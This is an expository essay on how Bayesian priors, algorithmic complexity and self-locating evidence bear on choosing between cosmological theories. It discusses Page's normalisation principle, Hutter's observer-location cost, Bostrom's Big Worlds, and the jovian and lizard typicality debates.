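(1/512) × (511/512)^999 ≈ 0.00028

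The observation therefore favours the one-observation theory by about 3,600 to 1, so the many-observation theory can end up more probable only if its prior probability is more than about 3,600 times as high.

The theory's likelihood would be highest with N = 1,000, at about 0.00037. But the theory would then have to specify the number 1,000, and the one-observation theory, which specifies the same number, would be simpler and fit better. Choosing 512 lowers the likelihood by only a quarter, and 512 is much easier to specify. It is 2⁹, or a one followed by nine zeros in binary, so we only need to specify the nine. In general, Page sets N to the largest power of two that doesn't exceed j, which keeps the likelihood always more than 1/(4j).

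To assign priors, Page ranks all theories from the simplest to the most complex. There are 2ᵇ strings of b binary digits, so a theory that takes b digits to state has a rank of roughly 2ᵇ. This puts the one-observation theory at about rank 1,000 and the many-observation theory at about rank 10. The table shows the posterior odds for three ways the prior might fall as theories become more complex.

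| Prior | Prior odds for many observations, j = 1,000 | Posterior odds, j = 1,000 | Posterior odds, j = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as the inverse square of the rank | 10,000 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 for many | 710 to 1 for many |
| Halves at every rank | 10²⁹⁸ to 1 | 10²⁹⁴ to 1 for many | 10³⁰¹⁰¹⁷ to 1 for many |
| Halves with every binary digit of description | 100 to 1 | 36 to 1 for one | 70 to 1 for one |

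Page uses the inverse-square prior as an illustration and has advocated the prior that halves at every rank. With the inverse-square prior, the odds in favour of many observations are about j/(4(log₂ j)²), which grows without limit as j increases. Page notes that the many-observation theory also leads at large j if the prior falls as any power of the rank greater than 1. But if that power is 1.1, j must be above about 10²⁵.

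The last row uses a prior of 2 to the minus description length, the usual choice in algorithmic theories of induction. A description of b binary digits has a rank of about 2ᵇ, so this prior is roughly one divided by the rank. The many-observation theory's prior is 100 times higher, but its likelihood is 3,600 times lower, so the odds are 36 to 1 in favor of the one-observation theory.

These priors can't be quite right, because the 2ᵇ strings of each length b would have a total prior of one, and there are infinitely many lengths. If each description shows where it ends, Kraft's inequality keeps the total from exceeding one. One way to write 1,000 in such a code is to state that nine digits follow the leading one, and then list them. The description of the many-observation theory also includes the nine, to specify 2⁹, but omits the list. That makes it nine digits shorter and the theory's prior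 512 times higher. The one-observation theory still leads by 3,600/512, or about 7 to 1, even without counting the digits that specify its rival's geometric distribution. For any large j, its lead in this code is between 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1.

### The price of a binary digit

The priors lead to different winners because they penalize information in the theory differently. Halving a likelihood has the same effect on the posterior as halving a prior. If the prior halves with every digit of description, each digit halves the posterior whether the theorist writes it into the theory or leaves it for the data to settle. The one-observation theory moves the digits that identify our data set into the theory, so its posterior gains or loses at most a constant factor.

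Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, set out the general result behind this. Let x be a string of binary data, and let K(x) be its complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A model is a finite set S of strings that includes x, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. One way to print x is to list the set and then pick out x by its position, which takes log₂|S| digits if the set has |S| members. Therefore

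K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + a constant

A theory that gives every string in S an equal share of the probability has a likelihood of 1/|S|. With a prior of 2 to the minus description length, its prior times its likelihood is 2 to the power −(K(S) + log₂|S|). The theory that allows only x has a likelihood of one, so its product is 2 to the power −K(x). Because K(x) is at most K(S) + log₂|S| plus a constant, no wider theory can score higher than the theory that allows only x by more than a constant factor, however much data we have.

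Page's inverse-square prior favours theories that leave information to the data. A description of b binary digits has a rank of about 2ᵇ and so a prior of about 2⁻²ᵇ, which means that each digit in the theory divides the prior by four, while a digit left for the data divides the likelihood by only two. A prior that halves at every rank penalises long descriptions far more. Page compares the one-observation theory to solipsism, which gives a higher likelihood to one's own experience but is less simple than a theory on which other people are real. He suggests that people reject solipsism because they unconsciously use priors that fall steeply enough with complexity. That may be true of people, but the normalisation principle doesn't require such priors.

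Even when two theories have almost equal posteriors, one may be the better explanation. Suppose 1,000 tosses of a coin give 700 heads in no particular order. A model that allows all sequences of 1,000 tosses leaves 1,000 binary digits to specify. A model that allows only sequences with 700 heads takes about ten digits to state the 700 and leaves 876 to specify. A model that allows only the actual sequence takes about 886 digits to state, for most such sequences, and leaves none to specify. The last two models each need about 886 digits in total, 114 fewer than the first.

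Gács, Tromp and Vitányi break the tie in *Algorithmic Statistics* by choosing the model with the shorter description, which is the 700-heads model. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) applies the same rule, under which a model containing only the data is adequate but not minimal. Bédard and Bergeron object that such a model includes all the accidental details of the data: "A good map of Montreal is not Montreal itself!" This is a judgment about explanation, made after the posteriors have turned out equal.

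### The cost of finding the observer

The same trade-off appears in theories in which computer programs generate universes. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, pointed out that a program to compute every computable universe can be much shorter than a program to compute just one. It spends every second step on the first program in a list, every second remaining step on the next, and so on through the list. Most individual universes have no such short program. Fewer than one string of binary digits in a thousand, for example, has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

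Hutter replies that a theory must also enable an observer to predict what they will see. A complete theory therefore has two parts, a program q that generates the universe and a program s that extracts the observer's experience from it. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s)

On this measure, the program that computes every universe loses the advantage of being short. To find our observations in its output, s must specify which universe is ours, and the natural way to do that is to give the program for that universe. The total is then only a constant longer than a theory of our universe alone. Whatever theory physicists discover, the theory that every computable universe exists will be nearly as good, but only because s has to include the physicists' theory.

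Specifying our location within one large universe takes much less information. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 binary digits. Picking out the Earth among the eight planets takes another 3, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics with gravity would fill about 20,000 characters, or 160,000 binary digits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Our location adds less than one per cent even to that shorter version. If a theory puts us in a random place in a vast universe, simpler laws can easily shorten its description by at least the 111 digits needed to locate us.

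The digits needed to locate an observer express the normalisation principle in logarithmic form. If a theory divides its unit of probability equally among 7 billion people, each gets 2⁻³³, and specifying one of them takes 33 binary digits. For theories that give only probabilities, Hutter adds a third term, −log₂ P(O|T), for the digits needed to specify what we saw. One of Hutter's examples is a string of 28 binary digits that looks random but is the beginning of π. A fair-coin theory allows every string and is very short, but it needs one more digit for each digit observed. A program for π is longer but needs no extra digits for the observations. If the program is 100 digits longer than the coin theory, it has the shorter total once more than 100 digits of π have been observed, and its advantage grows by one digit with each further observation, even though the coin theory allowed them all.

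A theory that allows everything can do much better if its shares are unequal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. Directions to a particular book would be as complicated as its text, unless some books had a special place, such as an altar for *Hamlet*. Schmidhuber gives universes unequal shares by choosing the program's digits at random, as in Solomonoff's theory. A universe with a b-digit binary program then gets a share of at least 2⁻ᵇ.

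The theory that every computable universe exists rules out none of them. With these shares, though, a rival theory that describes one computable universe in b digits, and is given a prior of 2⁻ᵇ for that length, can't become more probable than the theory of all universes by more than a constant factor. The rival's small prior offsets its advantage in likelihood, since the theory of all universes has a likelihood lower by about the same factor of 2⁻ᵇ. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* suggests different shares, which favour universes that a computer can generate quickly.

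### Counting simplicity twice

A theory's prior here depends on how long the theory takes to state, and its likelihood depends on how widely it spreads its probability. Bayesians therefore don't reward simplicity twice when they give simple theories higher priors and flexible theories lower likelihoods. Each digit appears once in Hutter's total, either in the theory or in what the theory leaves open.

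A theory can be penalized twice for the same adjustable parameter. Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. One way to score a theory with an unknown bias is to write the best-fitting value into the theory. By Hutter's rule, n observations justify about ½ log₂ n binary digits for each parameter, which is 3.3 digits here. The other way is to average over the possible values of the bias. With a uniform prior, the Occam factor is then 0.124, a penalty of 3.0 digits. The two penalties are nearly equal because both account for having to find the value of the bias. Averaging over the biases and then lowering the theory's prior by another 3.3 digits for having an adjustable parameter would therefore count the same penalty twice.

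Page's inverse-square prior counts a theory's length twice, because it lowers the theory's probability by two digits for every digit of description. Bayes' theorem works with any prior that sums to one, so this isn't an error in the calculation, but anyone who accepts Page's result needs a reason for penalizing length so heavily.

### Whether simple theories are more often true

Hutter offers a proof that the simplest theory is most likely to predict correctly. The proof assumes that every computable universe exists and that ours is equally likely to come from any program of up to L binary digits, where L is very large. If a program of l digits reproduces our observations, we can add any digits to its end without changing what it does, so it has about 2^(L−l) versions. A program ten digits shorter has 1,024 times as many. We are therefore most likely to be in the universe with the shortest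 program that fits our observations.

The preference for short programs comes from giving equal chances to programs instead of to the universes they produce. Hutter points out that if all strings of observations were equally likely, no pattern in the past would tell us anything about the next observation. Someone who doubts that simple theories are more often true can just as well doubt that we should give all programs equal chances.

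Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) examines a related argument that doesn't assume all these universes exist. Solomonoff's prediction method gives a sequence more probability if shorter programs produce it, so it appears to prefer simplicity. Solomonoff also proved that the method's predictions converge on the true probabilities if the data come from an effective source, meaning one whose probabilities a computer can approximate ever more closely from below. If almost any realistic source is effective, a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

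Sterkenburg rejects the argument by rewriting the method in Bayesian terms. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published a theorem in 2013 showing that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the weighted averages of all effective sources that give every source a prior above zero and use priors a computer can approximate in the same way. Any Bayesian average over a numbered list of sources converges if the true source is on the list. Sterkenburg concludes that the two steps of the argument show only that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

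The proof of convergence doesn't depend on simplicity. Under the logarithmic score, the expected total loss from predicting with the average instead of the true source is at most −log₂ of the true source's prior. This limit is 3 bits for a prior of 1/8 and 1,000 bits for a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, however long the sequence. Someone who gave some very complicated sources higher priors than simple ones would still learn when a simple source was true, though perhaps more slowly.

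The meaning of "simple" is also unclear here, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Changing the computer changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like, so a suitable computer can make any finite sequence simple. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of *Hamlet*, which we can describe by its title to someone who knows the play by heart, but only by the whole text, perhaps compressed, to someone without a copy. They also note that any prior can pass for a preference for simplicity, since we can design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

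Sterkenburg finds effectiveness more convincing as a limit on our methods than as an assumption about the world. Any prediction method we could use must be one that a computer can at least approximate, and Solomonoff's predictor will eventually do as well as any of these. Ebtekar and colleagues develop a similar defence. They measure program length relative to the information someone already has, and prove that a rival can do much better only if its program contains further information about the data. A program that included next year's sporting results would predict those results far better, but nobody can write it today. This gives a forecaster a reason to favour short programs without assuming that the world is simple.

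## Whether the evidence is that an observation occurs or that we make it

Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, pointed out that if the universe is big enough, someone in it measures 2.7 whether the true temperature is 2.7 or 3.1. If our evidence is only that this measurement occurs, we can't use it to decide between a theory that puts the temperature at 2.7 and one that puts it at 3.1, even though the measurement looks like strong evidence against the second theory.

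### Bostrom's Big Worlds

Black holes give off particles at random, a process called Hawking radiation. There is a tiny chance that the particles form a boot, a computer, or a human brain having any particular experience. Molecules in a cloud of gas could in principle collide to form such a brain too. So in a universe with infinitely many black holes, every possible human observation occurs with probability one. Bostrom calls a universe a Big World if it is large and random enough to make this highly probable.

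Let B be the proposition that we live in a Big World, T a theory compatible with B, and E the proposition that someone makes a certain observation. By Bayes' theorem,

P(T|E and B) = P(T|B) × P(E|T and B) / P(E|B)

In a Big World (B), someone makes the observation (E) whether or not the theory T is true, so P(E|T and B) and P(E|B) are both about one. They cancel in Bayes' theorem, leaving the probability of T essentially unchanged. For example, the evidence that someone measures 2.7 kelvin supports a temperature of 3.1 kelvin just as well as one of 2.7.

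Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine showed that anyone can save a theory from refutation by changing some auxiliary assumption. Bostrom argues that Big Worlds pose a more radical problem, because theories consistent with the same evidence usually still give it different probabilities, but Big World theories all give it the same probability.

Bostrom treats the result as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes one of its premises by leading to an absurd conclusion. The derivation works for any theory T, so in a Big World no observation could bear on any scientific question, whether in chemistry, medicine or cosmology. After discovering that the universe is big, astronomers could learn nothing more from their telescopes. Even that discovery would be in doubt, because the Big World theory would imply that the observations supporting it were worthless as evidence.

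It doesn't help much to count only accurate observations, so that nobody "observes" 2.7 kelvin unless a working instrument shows it. The random processes that can produce a brain can also produce a laboratory around it, with an instrument that shows any reading and an observer who reads it correctly. Bostrom allows that these processes may not be able to produce something as large as a supercluster of galaxies, but most of science deals with smaller things.

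Bostrom rejects the premise that our evidence is E. We know that we measure 2.7 kelvin, not only that someone does. "We make this observation" entails "someone makes this observation", but not the other way round, and a rational person uses all the relevant evidence. The stronger statement is a self-locating proposition, meaning that it is about who, where or when we are, and not only about what the world as a whole contains.

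To give this proposition a likelihood, Bostrom proposes the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the group they might have found themselves in, for all they knew beforehand. If the temperature is 2.7, nearly everyone who measures it properly gets 2.7. If it is 3.1, only people with faulty instruments, delusions or very unusual surroundings do. A far larger fraction of observers therefore measure 2.7 on the first theory, and the probability that we do is far larger too. These probabilities express how confident we should be, given what we know, so the assumption doesn't require that a lottery assigned us our bodies.

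Suppose a fair coin toss determines the beard colors of three people in separate rooms. Heads gives two of them black beards and one a white beard, and tails gives one a black beard and two white beards. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. If your evidence is only that someone has a black beard, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, because that was certain either way. If your evidence is that you have a black beard, the probability of heads rises to 2/3, because that had a probability of 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails.

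### A universe, a hotel and a laboratory

In Page's universe of 1,000 regions, one observer sees D₁ and 999 see D₂. Suppose a rival theory reverses these numbers, and we see D₂. Both theories give D₂ an existence probability of 1, so the fact that D₂ occurs doesn't favour either theory. If every region counts equally, the first-person probability of D₂ is 0.999 under the first theory and 0.001 under the rival, so our seeing D₂ favours the first theory by 999 to 1. Page elsewhere compares two theories that differ in the same way, but with one observation against a million, which would give a Bayes factor of a million.

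In most experiments the choice makes no difference. If a laboratory runs an experiment once and nobody else runs it anywhere, D₂ occurs exactly when D₁ doesn't, so the existence probabilities sum to one and equal the first-person probabilities. They differ only when two observers can get different results.

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) give an example of this with a hotel instead of a universe in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*. You and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms of a hotel. You can't remember whether you read that 20 of the rooms are red or that only one is, and you think the two equally probable. You all choose rooms at random, and yours turns out to be red.

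The hotel is full and has at least one red room, so "Someone is in a red room" was bound to be true, and you would learn nothing about the hotel from it. "I am in a red room" has a probability of 20/21 if the hotel is mostly red and 1/21 if it isn't. The Bayes factor is therefore 20, and the probability that the hotel is mostly red rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Someone who had come alone would reason the same way about their room, and it would be strange if the arrival of 20 friends made its colour worthless as evidence.

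Dorr and Arntzenius then consider a vast but finite universe. On one theory, a certain physical constant is 34.31, and on another it is 34.59. Many people throughout the universe measure the constant with the same fairly reliable experiment. On the first theory, about 1/20 of them get 34.31, and on the second about 1/1000 do. You do the experiment and get 34.31.

If the universe is large enough, somebody gets 34.31 on either theory, so knowing that somebody got it doesn't help us choose between them. But the probability that you get it is 1/20 on the first theory and 1/1000 on the second. Dorr and Arntzenius say that the result multiplies the odds on the first theory by 20, but the fractions they state give a Bayes factor of 50 (1/20 divided by 1/1000). The result is strong evidence with either factor, and a rule that ignored it would prevent anyone in a large universe from measuring anything.

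### Humans and jovians

Hartle and Srednicki count only the existence of our data as evidence. They take the data to be everything that human scientists collectively know, including every record of every experiment and "every available description of every leaf". In their view, observers with other data don't matter, however many there are.

Their reason is that human scientists are a physical system, and the description of that system is already part of the data. In their words, "We are not a disembodied entity" that some process selected to fit a particular physical description. On this view, once a theory gives the probability that a system with our data exists, there is no further question of how probable it was that we would be that system.

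Hartle and Srednicki's main example compares two theories of the development of life. One predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere, and the other predicts none. Because Jupiter is much larger than the Earth, these jovians would greatly outnumber humans. Someone who assumes that humans are typical of the intelligent beings in the solar system will therefore reject the first theory and conclude that there are no jovians. Hartle and Srednicki find it absurd to conclude this without looking at Jupiter.

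Suppose each theory gives a probability, P(H, J|T), that there are H humans and J jovians alive today. When Hartle and Srednicki wrote, there were 6.57 billion humans, a number they call H\*, and nobody had counted any jovians. The likelihood is then the total probability of every case with the right number of humans:

P(D|T) = P(H\*, 0|T) + P(H\*, 1|T) + P(H\*, 2|T) + …

Two theories that predict the number of humans equally well have the same likelihood, whatever they predict about jovians. Someone who assumes typicality multiplies each term by H\*/(H\* + J), the probability that a being picked at random from the solar system is human. If a theory predicts 999 jovians for every human, this factor is 0.001, so our being human lowers the theory's likelihood by a factor of 1,000.

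They say the factor would be correct if someone had drawn one intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found that it was human. But nobody has made such a draw, and they call it the selection fallacy to calculate as though somebody had. They add that they are both human, so if each had been drawn separately at random, the factor would have to be squared. The evidence against the jovians would then be a million to one, and would grow with every human they met.

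Squaring the factor would certainly be wrong, but that doesn't show that applying it once is wrong. Given that one author is human, the other was almost certain to be human too, with or without jovians, because colleagues at the same university live on the same planet. So the second author adds almost nothing to the evidence. Someone who assumes typicality can accept this and still count the first author.

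Hartle and Srednicki accept that someone who prefers theories on which humans are typical can give those theories higher priors, for instance in proportion to the fraction of intelligent beings that are human. But they say this is a preference and should be stated as one, because no data support it. They point to Christiaan Huygens, who reasoned in 1698 that the Earth was a typical planet and that the other planets must therefore have inhabitants and some liquid that served as water.

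Dorr and Arntzenius quote a similar example from the physicist Sean Carroll. Two theories are identical except that one puts 10 trillion intelligent lizards on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. If we are typical observers, the lizard theory implies that we would probably be lizards. We aren't, so we could rule the theory out without collecting any data about Tau Ceti, which Carroll thinks we obviously can't do. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) treats the jovian and lizard examples as raising the same worry, that nobody has said clearly which beings we are supposed to be typical of.

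The size of the effect depends on who else exists. If the only observers are the lizards and about 7 billion humans, our being human favours the theory without lizards by about 1,400 to 1. But Dorr and Arntzenius point out that Carroll doesn't say what the theories imply about the rest of the universe. If both theories imply that there are a quadrillion other observers elsewhere, the lizards increase the total by only one per cent, and our being human favours the theory without them by only 1.01 to 1. In a universe with many inhabited planets, the assumption of typicality therefore provides almost no evidence about any one of them.

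### Calculating as if we had been selected

Page agrees that all the observers exist and that no process selected us from among them. But that doesn't settle how to calculate probabilities, because an observer in the universe of 1,000 regions doesn't know before looking whether they will see D₁ or D₂. Calculating as if we had been selected is a way to assign probabilities to the two. Page compares this to calculating as if a quantum measurement had a single outcome, which even people who believe in many worlds do.

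Page also agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory isn't false just because it makes us atypical, since a high enough prior can make up for a low likelihood. An atypical observation also doesn't always count against a theory. Dorr and Arntzenius describe a theory on which we get result A in an experiment, while almost everyone else who does it gets B. Our result is as atypical as it could be, but the theory assigns it a probability of one.

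The normalisation principle doesn't determine how much probability each observation should get. First-person probabilities of 0.5 each for D₁ and D₂ would also sum to one, and would remove the advantage of the theory on which most observers see D₂. Page also has to assume that all 1,000 regions count equally, which he calls reasonable. Srednicki and Hartle later added an assumption about which of the observers we are, but it need not weight the regions equally.

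Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, defend equal counting by its results. If all 1,000 observers bet on D₂ before looking, 999 of them win. No other rule that all of them could follow with the same information does better. Garriga and Vilenkin add that physicists already reason this way. Someone who reports a measurement as 5.0 ± 0.1 treats the result as a random sample from a bell curve. Without that assumption, the result would give no information about the quantity measured.

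The newest defence, in Azhar, Guth and Namjoo's *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026), is similar. They hold that observers should make predictions as if chosen at random from all those who share exactly the same beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. They argue that, if the theory is correct, this maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly, and that without some assumption of typicality, observations could rule out almost no theory. Azhar was more doubtful in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), which concludes that the assumption is "more questionable than has been generally claimed", partly because other assumptions may predict our data better.

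The argument from winning bets is stronger for predictions than for tests of theories. It starts from a theory that specifies how many observers see each result, and shows how to bet if that theory is true. Someone choosing between theories can't count winners without first deciding which theory to use. But once a theory has given a probability for our next observation, it would be odd not to use that probability as the theory's likelihood after the observation. Page cites Bousso, Freivogel and Yang's argument that otherwise we couldn't reject any theory until we knew how many other laboratories there were, which "would put an end to experimental science".

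Garriga and Vilenkin suggest a way to keep the factor and avoid the absurd result in the jovian case. According to the self-indication assumption, which remains controversial, our existence is evidence for theories with more observers. If one theory predicts 1,000 times as many intelligent beings in the solar system as the other, learning that you are one of them multiplies its odds by 1,000. Then learning that you are human, not jovian, divides them by 1,000. The two steps cancel, so whether jovians exist remains an open question.

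Dorr and Arntzenius think the self-indication assumption is worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Nobody knows how easily intelligent life evolves. But the assumption implies that, if the universe is finite, we should already be confident that intelligent life evolves very easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers. Dorr and Arntzenius would rather accept that our being human is evidence against the jovians and the lizards, if these really are the only other observers.

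### Lizards, toes and base pairs

To make this easier to accept, Dorr and Arntzenius ask what about the lizards makes the conclusion seem wrong. They compare four theories of how often life evolves. In each theory, creatures like us have a tiny chance ε of evolving in a given solar system, and the number of solar systems is finite but far greater than 1/ε. Creatures like us therefore almost certainly exist on all four theories.

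| Theory | Creatures with a chance of ε | Other creatures, with a chance of 10,000ε |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Human-like, with five toes on each foot and DNA that uses two base pairs | None |
| T1 | Human-like | Lizard-like |
| T2 | Human-like, with five toes on each foot | Human-like, with six toes on each foot |
| T3 | Human-like, with DNA that uses two base pairs | Human-like, with DNA that uses three or more base pairs |

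If all these creatures count as observers, exist in similar numbers and live equally long, our evidence favours T0 over each of the others by about 10,000 to 1. This seems right for T3. If biologists had known both theories before they investigated human DNA, they would have expected three or more base pairs under T3 and two under T0. Finding two would have been excellent evidence for T0, even though T3 also implies that creatures with two exist somewhere.

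T2 differs from T3 only in that people have always known how many toes they have. But the order in which we learn things doesn't normally affect what we should believe once we know them all, so a toe count made long ago is as good evidence as a DNA test made last week. T1 is only slightly different. Its lizards have scales and cold blood instead of an extra toe or an extra base pair, and Dorr and Arntzenius suspect that the more fully someone describes the lizards, the less this difference will seem to matter.

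Dorr and Arntzenius acknowledge a gap in the argument. If the lizards' mental lives are very different from ours, they may not be observers in the relevant sense. We need some limit on what counts as an observer, because if rocks counted, our not being rocks would be strong evidence that rocks are rare. But the limit can also be too narrow. If only creatures with five toes counted, no evidence could persuade us that we had six. Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that there is a sharp line, and would let reasonable people draw it in different places or give some creatures partial weight. Two reasonable people could then disagree about how strongly our being human counts against the lizards, though they could hardly disagree about the base pairs.

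### Neal's very detailed evidence

"Someone is in a red room" leaves out almost everything a hotel guest knows. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed using all of the guest's memories as evidence. The evidence is then that someone exists with exactly those memories, including details as minor as the name of a kindergarten teacher. The method is "full" because it uses every memory, and "non-indexical" because it leaves out the guest's claim that "these memories are mine."

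In Neal's example, an experiment has an unknown number of subjects, N, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence is only that some subject got this sequence, the probability of N = 1 falls from 0.05 to 0.009, and the probability of N = 20 rises to 0.069. These numbers can't be right, because you had to get some sequence, and which one you got is not evidence of how many other subjects there are.

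Your evidence also includes the rest of your memories. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given subject has all of them. The probability that one of n subjects has them and also gets heads, tails, tails is very nearly n × ε × 1/8. The factors ε and 1/8 are the same for every n, so they cancel, and the probability of N = n becomes n/210, which is 0.005 for one subject and 0.095 for 20. The sequence of tosses no longer affects this probability. Larger experiments remain more probable, but only because they had more places to fill and so were more likely to recruit you.

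The same reasoning applies to the hotel: a person with exactly your memories is 20 times as likely to be in a red room if there are 20 red rooms as if there is one, so the Bayes factor is again 20. Hartle and Srednicki also include all available information in the data, so they can give the same answer. The hotel therefore refutes only a version of the existence view that omits some of this information from the evidence.

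Neal's method also leaves the odds that there are beings on Jupiter unchanged, because they don't affect the chance that a human with your memories exists. Neal discussed such beings a year before Hartle and Srednicki did, supposing that there would ever be at most 10¹² humans, but 10¹⁶ Jupiter-beings if there were any. If you treated yourself as a random sample of both, finding that you are human would divide the odds that Jupiter-beings exist by about 10,000. Neal rejects this conclusion, partly because it depends on how intelligent the beings must be to count.

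For the same reason, the method favours neither T0 nor T3 given all the evidence, since both give creatures like us the same chance. On this method, the discovery of two base pairs favours T0 by about 10,000 to 1, but before the discovery T3 was favoured by the same amount, because it predicts about 10,000 times as many creatures who might have had your other memories. Dorr and Arntzenius reject that starting point, just as they reject the self-indication assumption. Neal shows that the method and the assumption give the same results in any universe that isn't excessively large.

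All this depends on ε being so small that probably nobody else has your memories. Neal estimates how large the universe would have to be for this to fail. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. If each stores just one bit, there are 2 to the power 10¹¹ possible sets of memories, or about 10 to the power 30 billion. Even if every star in the observable universe had a planet with 10 billion people in each of 10 billion generations, there would be only 10⁴² observers. For a duplicate to be likely, the whole universe would have to be larger than the observable part by a factor of nearly 10 to the power 30 billion.

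The method stops working once duplicates are common, and the case of the physical constant shows how. In the table, we suppose that a certain number of people share all your memories up to the moment of the result, and that each independently gets 34.31 with probability 1/20 on the first theory and 1/1000 on the second.

| People with your earlier memories | Someone gets 34.31, first theory | Someone gets 34.31, second theory | Bayes factor from existence | Bayes factor from first-person probabilities |
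|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.095 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 50 |

If only one person has your memories, the two kinds of evidence agree. If 10,000 people do, at least one of them almost certainly gets 34.31 on either theory, so knowing that someone did doesn't help you choose between the theories. Specifying your memories in more detail helps only until the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of those too.

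Neal accepts that the method fails in an infinite universe, which many theories of the early universe imply, but recommends ignoring the problem for now. He argues that a universe large enough to cause trouble is so far beyond anything we observe that its size should hardly matter to conclusions about our own region. He adds that such a universe would also raise problems for everyday decisions, because if everything happens somewhere, it is hard to say why anyone should try for a good outcome here. Garriga and Vilenkin reply that they are discussing exactly the kind of universe that Neal sets aside. Dorr and Arntzenius call Neal's advice "patently unreasonable".

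On this method, the evidence also favours larger universes over smaller ones until duplicates become likely, because a person with exactly your memories is more likely to exist in a universe with more people. Unless the priors are strongly against universes that large, we end up confident that we live in one, and there the method no longer lets us learn anything from experiments. Dorr and Arntzenius describe this as a threat of "a truly paralysing sceptical collapse".

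The last resort is to make the evidence so detailed that no two people could share it, however large the universe. It might include the exact value of some continuous quantity in your brain. Even among infinitely many people, the probability that anyone has exactly that value could be zero. We would then need a rule for updating on evidence that had a probability of zero, and Dorr and Arntzenius note that choosing such a rule raises many of the same puzzles as choosing first-person probabilities. They also doubt that anyone has such evidence, because no one's beliefs could track a quantity in their own brain that precisely.

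## How the unit of probability is divided among observations

If our evidence is that we make an observation, a theory has to give some probability to our being each of the observers who might make it. The normalisation principle requires these probabilities to add up to one but doesn't determine what they are. Srednicki and Hartle use a toy universe to show that an observation can be evidence under one set of probabilities but not under another, even though both sets obey the principle.

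### A universe of red and blue cycles

Suppose a toy universe goes through 100 cycles, each either red or blue. The colours could stand for two temperatures of the cosmic microwave background. On one theory, all 100 cycles are red. On the other, 10 are red and 90 are blue. Each cycle has the same probability p of containing an observer. Observers always see the colour correctly, and we see red.

If the evidence is only that someone sees red, the likelihood of a theory with R red cycles is one minus the probability that all of them are empty:

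1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

When p is 0.9, this is below one by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the all-red theory and by 10⁻¹⁰ under the ten-red theory, so the evidence favours neither.

If we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe, the probability that we see red is about 1 on the all-red theory and 0.1 on the ten-red theory, so seeing red favours the all-red theory by 10 to 1.

We could also assume that we are equally likely to be any observer who sees red, and that we couldn't have been one who sees blue. The ten-red theory then gives red a probability of one and blue a probability of zero. These sum to one, as the principle requires, but the evidence again favours neither theory.

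| What we assume | Red, all-red theory | Red, ten-red theory | Blue, ten-red theory | Bayes factor for all red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that someone sees the colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| We could be any observer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| We could be any observer who sees red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Srednicki and Hartle call an assumption of this kind a xerographic distribution, after the photocopying process. If a universe contains several copies of our data, the distribution gives the probability that we are any particular one of them. It can also cover wider groups, such as all observers. To predict what we will see next, we multiply the probability of a result at each location by the probability that we are there, then add the products. Without such a distribution, we cannot predict our own next observation, even from a complete physical theory.

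The last row of the table satisfies the normalisation principle only because we wrote it after seeing red. Had we seen blue, the assumption that we are typical of those who share our data would have put all the weight on blue. Stated in advance, this assumption gives a probability of one to whichever colour we see, like the forecaster who announced every face of the die. Page's ban on choosing the list of possible observations to fit what we saw must also apply to the weights.

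Srednicki and Hartle would test the weights instead. They assign a prior to each xerographic distribution, as they do to each theory, and use the data to compare the combinations. If the ten-red theory is true, seeing red favours the last row of the table over the middle one by 10 to 1. They admit that this success is trivial, but it affects the comparison between theories. If the two theories have equal priors, and so do the last two rows, the average likelihood is 1 for the all-red theory and 0.55 for the ten-red theory. The evidence then favours the all-red theory by only 1.8 to 1, down from 10 to 1.

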